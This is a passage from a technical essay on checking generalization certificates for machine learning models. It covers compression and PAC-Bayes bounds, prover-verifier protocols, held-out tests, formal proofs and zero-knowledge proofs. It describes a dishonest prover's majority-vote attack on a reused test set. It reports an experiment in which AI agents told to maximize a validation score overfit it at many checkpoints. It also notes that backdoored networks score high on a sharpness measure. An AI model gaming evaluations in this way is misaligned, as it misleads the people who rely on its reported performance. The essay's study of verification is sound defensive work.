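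Suppose a base model has memorized the answers to 20% of the 456,285 math problems and can solve half of all problems it hasn't seen. It scores 60% on S. The unadapted model needs no code, so the margin is only about 0.2 points, and the formula guarantees 59.8% accuracy on new problems, although the true figure is 50%. Fine-tuning might also make the model rely more on memorized answers, and the bound would count that as an improvement on new problems.

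If the developer can show that at most a fraction c of S leaked, and that the leaked examples are a random part of S, the verifier can correct for the leak. In the worst case the model gets all the leaked examples right, so an accuracy of a on S means an accuracy of at least (a − c)/(1 − c) on the rest. With a = 60% and c = 20%, this gives the correct 50%. But few developers publish their training data, and a search that finds no copies may have missed paraphrases or translations.

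Listing every weight in the code, as the LLaMA bounds do, avoids the problem. But fine-tuning sets are far too small for that, since a base model with four billion weights takes 16 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight. A better solution is to create the sample after the base model's release. This is relatively easy for synthetic data such as the database questions, but for math problems, somebody has to write hundreds of thousands of new ones.

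### Repeated attempts

A prover can try any number of models on one sample, because the bound holds for every possible code at once. But δ does not account for drawing many samples and reporting only the best result. At δ = 0.05, the chance that the bound fails on at least one of 14 independent samples can be as high as 51%.

If the prover declares all attempts, the verifier can correct for them by dividing δ by their number. For a thousand attempts, this adds only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to the bound's ln(1/δ) term. The same correction applies when a company computes many certificates and advertises one. Lamb and colleagues report 40 bounds for their smallest adapters, each at 95% confidence, so up to two could be false on average. For all 40 to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound would need another 3.7 nats.

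Secret attempts are harder to deal with, but a verifier can allow for them by lowering the δ for the sample draw, which adds little to the margin when the code is long. The math adapter's code contributes more than 5,000 nats, so lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a trillion adds only about 0.02 percentage points. Even if the prover secretly drew a million samples, the chance that any of them was misleading would then be at most one in a million. The effect is larger for the 80-bit judge on Egida, where the same change in δ raises the bound from 39.6% to about 43%.

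This protects only against redrawing the whole sample. There are about 2^900,000 ways to choose half of 900,000 problems, and no usable δ could cover them all.

### A protocol for parties who distrust each other

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Lamb and colleagues set out a procedure for a prover and a verifier. The following protocol is an original analysis, which puts the conditions of their theorems into a workable order:

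1. The prover hands over the decoder, including the base model, the random seeds, the decompression software and the program that grades answers. Both parties agree on the data distribution, the loss, δ and the formula for the bound. The verifier keeps a copy of the decoder or a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
2. A source that the verifier trusts draws S from the agreed distribution and gives it to the prover.
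3. The prover trains a model by any method and submits one code.
4. The verifier decodes it in isolation.
5. The verifier picks examples from S at random, runs the decoded model on them and computes the bound.

The protocol relies mainly on the order of its steps. S doesn't exist until step 2, so nobody can hide it in the decoder. This also rules out contamination, as long as the source creates new examples instead of drawing from an old public dataset. The prover can't tailor the model to the step 5 test because the verifier chooses the test examples after receiving the code.

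Under these conditions, the protocol is sound in the sense used for interactive proofs. Whatever the prover does in step 3, the verifier computes a false bound with probability at most δ. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, because the union bound covers every code the prover could submit.

An honest prover may fail because the model isn't good enough, and will want to try again. If the prover submits a new code with the same S, the verifier needs new random test examples and a new share of δ for step 5 only. If S changes, the entire bound needs a new share of δ. The parties could agree in advance to use δ/2 for the first attempt, δ/4 for the second and so on.

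The verifier now has to trust the source instead of the prover. The source might be a regulator or an independent benchmark organization, but if it could also supply fresh test data after step 3, most of this procedure would be unnecessary.

### Testing on a few thousand random examples

Running the decoded model on all of S can be expensive. With 64 answers per prompt, the math sample would require 29 million answers and the database sample 163 million. Zhu and colleagues therefore prove a version of their bound that uses only m randomly chosen prompts. For n prompts in total, k answers per prompt and a code of L bits, with probability at least 1 − δ,

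accuracy on new prompts ≥ accuracy on the m prompts − √( ln(3/δ) / 2m ) − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(3/δ)) / 2n )

The first square root accounts for the error from testing only part of the sample S. Once the model, the sample and the random noise for generating answers are final, every prompt in S has a fixed score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality for a single model then limits how far the average score of randomly chosen prompts can be from the average over all of S.

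With m = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, this term is 2.2 percentage points. It does not depend on n, so it is the same for a sample of 2.5 million prompts as for one of 400,000. Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 20,500 prompts. The verifier doesn't need the rest of S, because the trusted source can pick the 4,096 prompts and send only those.

The model must be final before anyone picks the prompts. Otherwise, the test needs its own union bound over all possible codes, and for the math adapter the 2.2 points become 81. (The last line of the proof states the result for all models at once, but the sampling term covers only one model.)

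Zhu and colleagues added 4 bits for choosing among ten levels of rounding, which accounts for the choice in the second square root but not in the first. If they compared the levels on the randomly chosen prompts, the sampling term has to cover all ten models and grows from 2.2 to 2.8 points. In the protocol, the prover makes such choices before submitting the code, so the verifier tests only one model.

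Repeating the published evaluation as a check takes a lot of compute. It requires 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts, or 262,144 in total, which is more than the roughly 205,000 generated in the two training stages that produced the adapter.

A verifier can do much better by asking for one answer per prompt. If the verifier picks both the prompt and the noise after the model is final, every answer is an independent draw whose expected score is the model's average accuracy on S. A single application of Hoeffding's inequality covers both kinds of randomness, and the 1/√k disappears. On math, 4,096 answers give a total margin of 9.8 points, while the published method uses 64 times as many answers and gives 10.9. Using all 262,144 answers with a separate random choice of prompt and noise for each would reduce the margin to 7.9.

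Grading must be reproducible too. The math grader that Zhu and colleagues used allows 30 seconds per response, so an overloaded computer could mark correct answers as wrong. The prover and the verifier should agree on a limit that doesn't depend on the machine's speed, such as a maximum number of computing steps.

The final arithmetic is simple, but it is worth redoing. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues also bound the average reward on database queries, where the reward is −1, 0 or 1. They report a lower limit of 0.56 for a measured value of 0.64, a gap of 0.08. The range of this reward is 2 instead of 1, which doubles every term, so the formula gives a gap of about 0.12. If they scored the whole dataset for this result, the sampling term drops out and the gap is about 0.07. Otherwise, the lower limit should be about 0.52.

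### Three kinds of certificate compared

The table estimates roughly how much compute checking takes, relative to the training that produced the model. The estimates assume that a training update takes three times as much compute as running the network once, and they leave out pretraining and any search for good settings.

| Certificate | Checking by the published method | Checking by random sampling |
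|---|---|---|
| Adapter code (math) | About 30% of training | Under 1% |
| Gaussian posterior (MNIST, trained prior) | About 170 times training | Under 1% |
| Requential code | 100–130% of training | No real saving |

An adapter code is the easiest to check. Decoding the math adapter means updating 249 weight matrices once, and almost all the remaining work is running the model. Safety judges take even less computing to check because they only produce a label. Checking Lamb and colleagues' bound takes one pass over the sample, while training on BeaverTails took two passes with updates, or about six times as much computing. Testing 4,096 random examples instead of all 300,567 would reduce the check to about 1/440 of the computing used for training, but loosen the bound by about two percentage points.

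With a Gaussian posterior, the verifier can recompute the KL divergence quickly, since it is a sum with one term per weight. Estimating the empirical risk takes much longer. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, like Dziugaite and Roy, used 150,000 random networks, and testing each of them on 30,000 images takes 4.5 billion classifications.

Most of that work is unnecessary for a check. The inequality they use to account for the limited number of networks depends only on the number of independent draws. A verifier can therefore draw a new network and a random image 150,000 times and use the same inequality with the same allowance for error. This takes 150,000 classifications, 30,000 times fewer than before. The estimate becomes slightly noisier, by about 0.04 percentage points for a classifier with a 2% error. The verifier has to make the random draws, because a prover could try many sets of draws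 and report the most favorable.

Requential codes are the hardest to check, because decoding one means training the student again. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computing as ordinary training, or a third more if the decoder can't reuse its work from generating the text. Random sampling only speeds up measuring the loss after decoding.

The verifier's copy of the student must also match the prover's exactly at every step. Computers round as they add, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so their sums can differ slightly. A tiny difference in one weight can change the next batch of generated text, and the two copies then train on different data. As with the adapter codes, a mismatch can't make the verifier's bound false, but it could leave the verifier with a useless model and cause an honest prover to fail.

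The prover would also have to produce the code first, which Qiu and colleagues did not do. By their formula, if the teacher and student disagree equally at every step, the search for blocks of 200 tokens would take nearly 700 times as much compute as ordinary training. Blocks of 100 tokens would reduce this to about 23 times, but the code would grow from 2.2 to 3.1 bits per weight. Decoding takes equally long in both cases and requires no real text, so a requential certificate could greatly reduce the data the verifier needs, but it would save no computing time.

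## When a held-out test does the job better

In the protocol above, a trusted source draws the sample and gives all of it to the prover. The source could instead hold back a few hundred examples until the model is final. The verifier would then run the model on those examples, count its mistakes and compute an upper bound on its error rate, without a decoder, a code or a prior.

### Langford's test-set bound

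If a model has error rate p, each fresh example is like the toss of a coin that lands on "mistake" with probability p. The probability of at most k mistakes on m independent examples is then

sum over j = 0, …, k of C(m, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick j examples out of m. The sum falls as p rises, because a worse model is less likely to make so few mistakes. The binomial tail inversion B(k, m, δ), which the surrogate method applied to disagreements, is the largest p for which the sum is still at least δ. A computer can find it by trying values of p.

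Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, uses this to state the test-set bound. For any model h that somebody fixed without using the m test examples, with probability at least 1 − δ over their draw,

R(h) ≤ B(k, m, δ)

The bound fails only if the model makes so few mistakes on the test set that, at its true error rate, the probability of making that many or fewer is below δ. This happens with probability less than δ. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because it fails on a fraction δ of samples when the model's true error rate is large enough.

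Hoeffding's inequality is looser but simpler. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, it requires ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²) examples, or about 600. A two-sided bound requires 738. The table compares the two bounds for 600 examples.

| Mistakes | Error on the test | Hoeffding's bound | Binomial tail inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 60 | 10% | 15.0% | 12.2% |
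| 180 | 30% | 35.0% | 33.2% |

Neither formula contains the number of weights, so a held-out test on 600 examples is as informative for a model with a trillion weights as for one with ten.

Many researchers instead report the test error plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford warns that this is misleading when mistakes are rare. If a model makes no mistakes on the test, the interval has zero width, however few examples the test contained.

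### Six hundred examples instead of a certificate

Langford describes the test-set bound as a game in which a "Learner" tries to convince a "Verifier" that learning has taken place. The Learner commits to a model, the Verifier draws test examples, and the bound follows from the number of mistakes. The game for a training-set bound adds a first move, in which the Learner commits to a prior.

A verifier who can get fresh labeled examples has little reason to ask for a PAC-Bayes or compression certificate. A held-out test measures the deployed model itself, with no compression or added noise. It doesn't penalize the prover for random seeds, prompts and settings chosen during training. A base model that has memorized public datasets also gains no advantage on examples written after its release.

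When a verifier checks the math adapter by random sampling, the model answers 4,096 prompts from the certification sample and the margin is 9.8 points. Most of that margin arises because the prover had access to the sample during training. If the source had kept the same prompts secret until the adapter was final, the margin would have been 1.9 points.

The 80-bit safety judge is an even clearer case. Using 792 training examples, Lamb and colleagues certified with 95% confidence that its error on Egida is at most 38.2%. The judge mislabeled 28 of their 196 test examples, and binomial tail inversion then gives a bound of 19.1% at the same confidence.

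A held-out test can also certify a more accurate judge, because the adapter no longer has to be short. The best ordinary LoRA adapter for the same base model mislabeled 22 of the 196 test examples. Lamb and colleagues used those same examples to pick it from six adapters, so the test bound needs δ/6 in place of δ. Even so, the test bounds the adapter's error rate at about 18%, whereas the training-set bound for this adapter is vacuous.

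### Comparisons on the same data

A fair comparison between a test bound and a PAC-Bayes bound has to take the test examples out of the training data. Lamb and colleagues did this for their judges. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples and compared the resulting test bounds with PAC-Bayes bounds computed on the full set.

PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter than test bounds when the held-out share was small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. Test bounds became tighter at about 10% held out on Egida (79 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (134 examples), and at about 1% on Aegis (290 examples). On BeaverTails, where even 0.1% is 300 examples, the two kinds of bound stayed within three points of each other.

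The 27-point advantage is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured against a loose test bound. The PAC-Bayes bounds on Egida are a little under 40%, so the test bound must have been about 64%. A judge with a 15% error rate would get a bound that loose from a test on about six examples.

Bazinet and colleagues also got their tightest bounds for image classifiers from held-out data. They trained surrogates on a random subset of the data, called a random coreset, and tested them on the rest, so the bound doesn't depend on the surrogate's complexity. The resulting bounds for the target networks were 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10. Methods that use the examples to choose the subset need a larger margin to account for that choice, and the best of them, Pick-To-Learn, gave bounds of 3.9% and 57.1%.

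Even the 17.4% bound is high for a network with a 5.8% error rate. The method does not use labels for the 9,000 photographs on which it measures disagreement. Testing the network directly on those photographs with labels would give a bound of about 6.4% at the same 99% confidence. Labeling only 600 of them would give a bound of about 8.5%.

In *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, Kääriäinen and Langford (2005) compared a PAC-Bayes bound for linear classifiers with a plain test on a tenth of the data, and the test gave the tighter bound on all eight datasets. For neural networks, the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds use priors trained on part of the data. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) call experiments with such priors "an unduly complex way to get test bounds", because one could usually get much the same guarantee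 by keeping the network at the center of the prior and testing it on the remaining data.

### When every label is needed for training

Holding out examples can make the model worse. Langford points out that in some learning problems, a few more examples reduce the error from 50% to zero. Learning a parity function is one such problem. With 1,000 input bits, at least 1,024 parity functions fit 990 random examples. A learner who picks one of these at random is almost certainly wrong, and a wrong parity function has a 50% error rate. With 1,020 examples, usually only the right function fits. Holding out 30 of the 1,020 for a test would therefore usually raise the model's error from zero to 50%.

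The same conflict is milder on less extreme datasets. On a small heart-disease dataset, Kääriäinen and Langford trained a classifier on 90% of the labeled data and tested it on the rest. Its error was 20.4%, but the bound was 50.1%. They also trained ten classifiers on random resamples of the data and tested each on the roughly 37% of examples that its resample missed. Choosing one of the ten at random for each prediction gave a higher error, 23.3%, but a much lower bound, 36.6%.

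Training-set bounds ought to do best when data is scarce, since they use every example for both training and computing the bound. Langford found some support for this with decision trees. A bound based on the sequence of choices the training algorithm made was sometimes lower than one from a test on a held-out 20% of the data, mostly on the smaller datasets.

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) tested PAC-Bayes under favorable conditions, using simple artificial tasks with around 30 examples and a computer search for both the best prior and the best form of the bound. The resulting bounds were competitive with the commonly used Chernoff test bound, which is the kl form for a single fixed model, but the sharpest test bounds were tighter.

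Fine-tuning a capable model seems very different from the parity case. Lamb and colleagues trained adapters for Llama Guard 3 1B on 90% of each benchmark and chose among nine settings by the error on the remaining tenth. The chosen judges averaged 20.9% test error. Those trained on all the data and chosen by the PAC-Bayes bound averaged 21.7%, so holding out a tenth of the data did no visible harm.

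### Many submissions, one test set

A held-out bound covers one model, fixed before the test. If that model fails and the prover submits another, the result of the first test may have influenced the second model.

Suppose the verifier has 600 secret examples with two possible labels and reports the exact score of every submission. A dishonest prover submits 1,000 models that guess at random but always give the same answer to the same input. By luck, each typically scores about two points above or below 50%. The prover reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The small advantages add up, so the vote is right on about 85% of the test examples. The formula for a single fixed model would give an upper bound of about 18% on the vote's error, but its error on new examples is about 50%.

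Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 that developers can overfit a private test set in this way without seeing it. Real competitions also reuse test sets heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organizers of ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

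Honest researchers who reuse a test set seem to overfit to it much less than the theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes studies in which researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the researchers attributed most of this to differences between the old and new images, not to years of reuse. This is reassuring about published research, but it doesn't help a verifier, who has to assume that the prover may be running the majority-vote attack.

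The verifier can block the attack by answering only "pass" or "fail" and stopping at the first pass. Until then, the prover has heard only "fail", so the test examples can't influence which model it submits next. The submissions can therefore be treated as a list fixed in advance. A union bound over 1,000 of them raises the margin for 600 test examples from 5 to 9.1 points, and using about 2,000 examples brings it back to 5.

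Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied slightly more generous feedback. Their AI agents developed machine learning models and were told only whether each new model beat the best one so far. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible records of when the improvements came. Each record leads to one model, so a union bound over the records covers every model the agent could have produced. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

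This is a compression bound that uses the feedback as the code. The record of seven improvements takes about 24 bits. Fifty exact scores on 5,000 examples would take about 614 bits, which would give a margin of 21 percentage points by the same counting.

Bertran and colleagues report that agents did at least as well with one-bit feedback as with exact scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

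Limiting feedback gets harder when a benchmark measures several things. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), if the benchmark tracks the best result on a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only as the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If users can weight the criteria as they like, the required size rises to about √k, even when the number of criteria grows only logarithmically.

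Bounds based on code length hold for all codes at once, so they need no such precautions. Even a public sample with public scores is safe to reuse. This is an advantage for a shared benchmark, but only for base models that are older than the sample.

This advantage matters only after many submissions. The math adapter's margin is 10.9 points, on a sample of 456,285 prompts. If the source kept those prompts secret and never reused them, it could test 760 models on 600 prompts each, with a margin of 5 points per model, or about 265 models if all the results have to hold together with 95% confidence.

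### Explaining why a model generalizes

A held-out test measures an error rate but not its cause. Lamb and colleagues point out that an adapter of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same test bound if they make the same number of mistakes. The adapters' training-set bounds differ greatly, so researchers can use those bounds to study how an adapter's complexity relates to generalization.

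Picard-Weibel and colleagues are more skeptical about how much such bounds explain. They prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable value depends only on how training errors are distributed among models drawn from the prior. In their example, one of two models makes no mistakes on 500 training examples and the other is wrong half the time. A prior that weights them equally gives a bound of 6.2%. If models without mistakes made up only one millionth of the prior, the same formula would give about 19%.

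A low bound therefore shows that models with few training errors were reasonably common under the prior, but it doesn't explain why. Researchers may still learn something from comparing short and long codes, but a customer who wants to know how often a judge will be wrong needs only the held-out test.

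## Proving the calculation without redoing it

Recomputing a bound requires the model and at least some of the examples, and a company may want to keep both secret. The verifier also has to trust the formula, and Vashishtha's bounds show that a published formula can be wrong.

Software can check proofs of the theorem behind a bound, the numbers that go into it, and the training run that produced the model, but a proof of one is not evidence for the others.

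### A bound proved in Coq

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed logical rules. In *Certifying the True Error* (2019), Bagnall and Stewart used the proof assistant Coq to build MLCERT, a system that proves generalization bounds for specific trained networks.

Its main theorem is the union bound for a finite class H. The proof treats training as an unknown function from samples to models, so it also covers networks trained in ordinary software.

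Bagnall and Stewart trained two small networks on 240,000 handwritten digits from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST. Each had one hidden layer of ten units. For each network, a script then wrote a Coq file containing the weights, a bound and the bound's proof. The table converts their accuracies into error rates. The bounds allow a failure probability of one in a billion.

| Weights | Bits to describe the network | Training error | Bound from training images | Bound from 40,000 held-out images |
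|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 | 7.5% | 22.7% | 9.0% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 | 4.2% | 47.1% | 5.9% |

These networks are now of historical interest. Zhu and colleagues' math adapter takes half as many bits as the smaller network and adapts a model with four billion weights.

The Coq proof covers the formula and the size of H, but not everything in the table. Bagnall and Stewart assumed two textbook inequalities as axioms, along with some facts about vectors and floating-point numbers. Unverified code fed the images to the network and counted the correct answers, so a bug there could have made the training error wrong without affecting the proof.

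### Learning theory in Lean

Most recent work uses Lean, a newer proof assistant with a large shared library called Mathlib. Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) proved one of the classical bounds in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. StatsMLlib, which merges two earlier projects, now has 90 modules that include Hoeffding's inequality and Rademacher bounds, but there is no PAC-Bayes result in its list of contents. The work is slow partly because written proofs skip details. *AI4SLT* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem whose usual proof switches between two definitions of the integral that Lean treats as distinct.

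The most useful Lean theorem for certificates is in FLT_Proofs' *PAC-Bayes Bounds*. It is the union bound for a finite class in which each model h gets a share P(h) of δ, so setting P(h) to 2^(−L(h)) gives the compression bound. The theorem assumes two classes and one correct label per input, but it can be applied to the zero-one loss with any number of classes and any labels, including conflicting labels from crowdworkers. This works by taking each labeled example as the input, replacing h with a function that outputs whether h gets that example wrong, and setting the correct output to "no" for every example.

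FLT_Proofs also has a version for randomized classifiers, but it is much looser than the usual PAC-Bayes bound because it adds the entropy of the posterior to the KL divergence. The entropy is zero if the posterior puts all its probability on one model, so the bound is no looser in that case. But the added entropy would make the bound useless for the 471,000-weight network of Dziugaite and Roy. If we round each weight to a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation, the entropy and KL divergence add up to about six nats per weight, or 2.8 million nats instead of 5,144. The documentation lists the tight version as still to be proved.

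FormalSLT, another Lean library, has a PAC-Bayes theorem with the KL divergence alone. The theorem works for continuous distributions such as Gaussians. It also holds for all sample sizes from two upward at once, so a developer can recompute the bound as data arrive without using up more of δ. According to its description, the library does not claim to verify a machine learning system end to end.

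AI agents helped write FormalSLT. A 2026 workshop paper, *From Agents to Axioms*, describes how the project treats the agents' proofs as untrusted until Lean accepts them and an audit has listed every axiom they use. The project needs the audit because Lean lets an author add new axioms or skip a step with the placeholder "sorry". The version described in the paper has 412 theorems and lemmas.

A reader still has to check that the Lean statement matches the published one. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) comes with a Lean proof of a compression theorem, but not of the modules that proof imports or the last steps in deriving the published error rate. In *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026), the written proof constructs a particular learning algorithm, while one Lean theorem shows only that a suitable one exists. Both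 papers disclose these differences.

The theorem also has to apply to the program that customers run. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a Lean framework that runs a network and checks certificates about it using the same representation. Without a shared representation, a certificate may be correct for a network with slightly different padding or a different attention mask than the one customers run. The proof does not cover the low-level numerical code that TorchLean calls.

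### Proving the score of a secret model

A proof about secret data needs a way to stop the prover from swapping in different data. The standard tool is a cryptographic commitment, which Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) explain in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*. The prover publishes a value computed from a file. The value reveals nothing about the file (the commitment is "hiding"), and the prover can't later pass off a different file as the original (it is "binding").

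Commitments suit generalization bounds because the decoder or prior must be fixed before the sample S is drawn. A company can commit to it beforehand and open the commitment after the draw. For a held-out test, the company commits to the finished model instead.

If the company never wants to open the commitment, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses in machine learning into three groups. A proof of inference shows that a particular answer came from the committed model. A proof of testing shows that the committed model has the claimed accuracy on a declared test set. A proof of training shows that the model came from a declared training procedure on committed data.

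To build such a proof, the prover rewrites the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications on integers. The circuit takes the public claim and the secret data, and outputs zero only if the claim is true. The prover has to convert fractional weights to integers, so the guarantee covers a rounded version of the network. For steps that are not sums or products, such as the sigmoid function, the prover can show that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

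Producing the proof takes a lot of computing, but checking it usually takes much less than running the original computation. Some zero-knowledge proofs also need no messages from the verifier, so the company can publish one proof for all its customers. This answers Ngo and Kim's objection to interactive proofs.

For a compression bound, the prover could prove that the committed code has L bits and decodes to a model that makes k mistakes on S. Anyone can then calculate the bound from L, k, n and δ. The proof doesn't have to cover how the prover found the code.

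Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, save work in a similar way. Their system, PANDA, proves that no small change to a given input can change a secret network's answer. The proof needs simple upper and lower limits on each activation function, which take a long search to find but only a few comparisons to check. PANDA runs the search outside the proof and puts only the comparisons in it. For networks with more than 2.9 million weights, producing a proof took five minutes and verifying it took ten seconds. An earlier system for a related fairness property could handle only about 100 weights.

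PANDA's speed is encouraging, but its guarantee covers only inputs close to one chosen input. It does not bound the error rate on new examples.

### Spot checks on a published list of results

A verifier who can run the model can check a random sample of its outputs, which takes less computation and needs no cryptography. Suppose the owner of a safety judge publishes its verdicts on all 300,567 BeaverTails examples. The verifier reruns the judge on randomly chosen examples and rejects the list if any verdict differs. If at least 2% of the published verdicts differ from the judge's real ones, 150 checks will find a mismatch with at least 95% probability. If the list passes, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that it gives the judge's accuracy on the dataset to within two percentage points.

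Without the list, the verifier needs about 3,700 runs on random examples to estimate the accuracy that precisely. A one-point margin takes 300 checks with the list and 15,000 runs without it.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, by Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, develops this idea into a general theory. Let g be the difference between the largest error in a claim that the verifier should accept and the smallest error it should reject. Ignoring constants, the verifier needs 1/g evaluations of the model and an honest prover needs 1/g². Any protocol requires at least about 1/g evaluations by the verifier and about 1/g² by the two parties together. Simple spot checks reach these limits, but the prover has to send a long list. A more elaborate protocol uses the same number of evaluations and can greatly reduce communication.

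The theory also covers accuracy on new examples, but the savings there are smaller. Couteau and colleagues prove that the verifier still needs about 1/g² fresh examples from D, however much it interacts with the prover, unless the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. The protocol therefore helps when inputs are easy to collect but answers take a lot of work to evaluate. If an expert takes ten minutes to grade an answer, 300 gradings take 50 hours, while 15,000 take 2,500 hours.

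Synthetic data are an exception. If a public program generates each example from a random seed, both parties can reproduce any example, and the verifier needs to generate only about 1/g of them. The prover must not control the seeds, so Couteau and colleagues suggest deriving them from a public event that is hard to predict, such as a lottery draw.

Human graders make spot checks harder because an honest prover's grades may differ from the verifier's. If they disagree on a fraction κ of examples, the protocol works only when g is greater than 2κ. Two BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on 82% of responses, which makes κ 18%. The protocol would then need g to exceed 36 percentage points, which is useless for a judge with a 20% error rate. When g is 10 points, a disagreement rate of 2.5% is manageable, but it quadruples the number of evaluations for both parties.

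Spot checks also work well with zero-knowledge proofs. The owner of a secret model could commit to it and publish its results, then produce proofs of inference only for the examples the verifier picks.

### What a proof of training costs

Proving a training run means proving every update to the weights. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, does this for image classifiers. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) uses Kaizen's reported running times to estimate how long it would take to prove complete training runs of 150 passes over 50,000 images.

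A full proof of training for VGG-11, an 11-layer network, would take an estimated 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. That is about 15 minutes for each update on 16 images. For LeNet, a much smaller network, a full proof would take an estimated 26,016 hours, or about three years. Without a proof, training either network takes less than a day on one graphics processor.

A PAC-Bayes or compression bound doesn't need a proof of training because it holds however the prover trained the model. Proving the model's test results takes far less computation than proving its training. Kaizen takes about 55 seconds per image to prove a training update, and running the network is roughly a third of that work, so at the same speed a zero-knowledge proof of VGG-11's answers on 600 held-out images would take about three hours. By Hoeffding's inequality, the network's true error would be at most five percentage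 points above its error on those images, with 95% confidence.

A proof of training could still establish some facts that can't be checked from the finished model alone. It could show that a prior came from only half of a committed dataset, or that a base model's training data did not include S. It would also show which algorithm produced the model, which the verifier needs to know to apply the tight algorithm-specific bounds that Gastpar and colleagues studied. But at these speeds, proving the pretraining of a model with billions of weights is far from practical.

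The separate proofs also still need to be connected. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that let a user follow them from a model's answer all the way back to its training data.

### Directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation than proving the whole training run. It builds on the idea of flat minima, that a network generalizes better if small changes to its weights hardly affect its training loss. Their measure, directional sharpness, tests whether a network stays in a flat region under repeated small changes to its weights.

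The nudges come from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for flat regions. Starting from the finished network, the test takes five to ten SAM steps, each on 8 or 16 random training examples. At step t, the sharpness sₜ estimates how much the loss on those examples could rise within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

sₜ = ρ · (length of the gradient of the loss)

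The final score is the standard deviation of ln(sₜ²/lossₜ) over the steps. The experiments use a variant of sₜ that adjusts for the size of the weights. A low score means the sharpness relative to the loss stays steady, which Tan and colleagues interpret as a sign of good generalization.

The main evidence for that interpretation is a comparison of 1,152 image classifiers, which Tan and colleagues ranked by score and by the gap between test and training loss. The rank correlation was 0.90 in one configuration and 0.81 in another, compared with 0.60 for an older measure of sharpness.

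The theoretical support is weaker. Tan and colleagues prove that sₜ² stays bounded on average near a minimum that is stable under SAM, and that exponential growth of sₜ² rules out such a minimum. Neither result concerns error on new examples. The score also divides sₜ² by the loss. A lemma in the same paper shows that the average of sₜ² stays within fixed multiples of the loss whether or not the minimum is stable, so this division cancels much of the growth that the theorem is about.

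In further experiments, the score separated normal networks from faulty ones with nearly the same accuracy on the available test. For example, a network trained with 10% wrong labels scored more than five times as high as one trained on clean labels. Both were equally accurate on the standard test set, so a correct bound on their error for that kind of image would not separate them. The score may be more useful for finding hidden problems. A network with a backdoor, which changes its answer when a secret trigger appears in the image, scored about 16 times as high as a normal one.

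In another experiment, Tan and colleagues built a test of 100 images to hide the difference between two networks. Both had 90% accuracy on it, although their accuracies on the full test set were 75% and 88%. A random sample of 600 images would almost certainly have revealed the difference.

Tan and colleagues consider two situations. In an audit, the verifier has the training data and computes the score directly. This takes 0.21 seconds in the fastest configuration, compared with 0.92 seconds for the full CIFAR-10 test. In certification, the prover keeps the training data secret, commits to it and proves in zero knowledge that the score is below an agreed threshold. The table gives their estimates for five SAM steps on eight examples each.

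| Network | Proof of directional sharpness | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 24 minutes | 26,016 hours |
| AlexNet | 55 minutes | 63,830 hours |
| VGG-11 | 89 minutes | 118,671 hours |

Both columns are extrapolations from Kaizen's results. The proof is fast because it covers the equivalent of ten ordinary updates instead of hundreds of thousands.

The certificate proves that the score is below the threshold for the committed training data. It does not give a numerical bound on the error rate, and Tan and colleagues state that it does not prove the link between the score and generalization. They suggest choosing the threshold by computing the score for models of known quality on similar tasks. That is reasonable for spotting ordinary training problems, but a correlation among existing models doesn't stop a dishonest prover from building one that scores well and generalizes badly.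 Tan and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no measure can detect every kind of manipulation from the model and training data alone.

Even a perfect measure of the generalization gap would not show that a network is accurate, because a network that guesses at random has almost no gap. In the certification experiments, the verifier has the model and lacks only the training data. With 600 fresh labeled examples, it could run the model on them and bound the error rate directly.

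### Where the committed data came from

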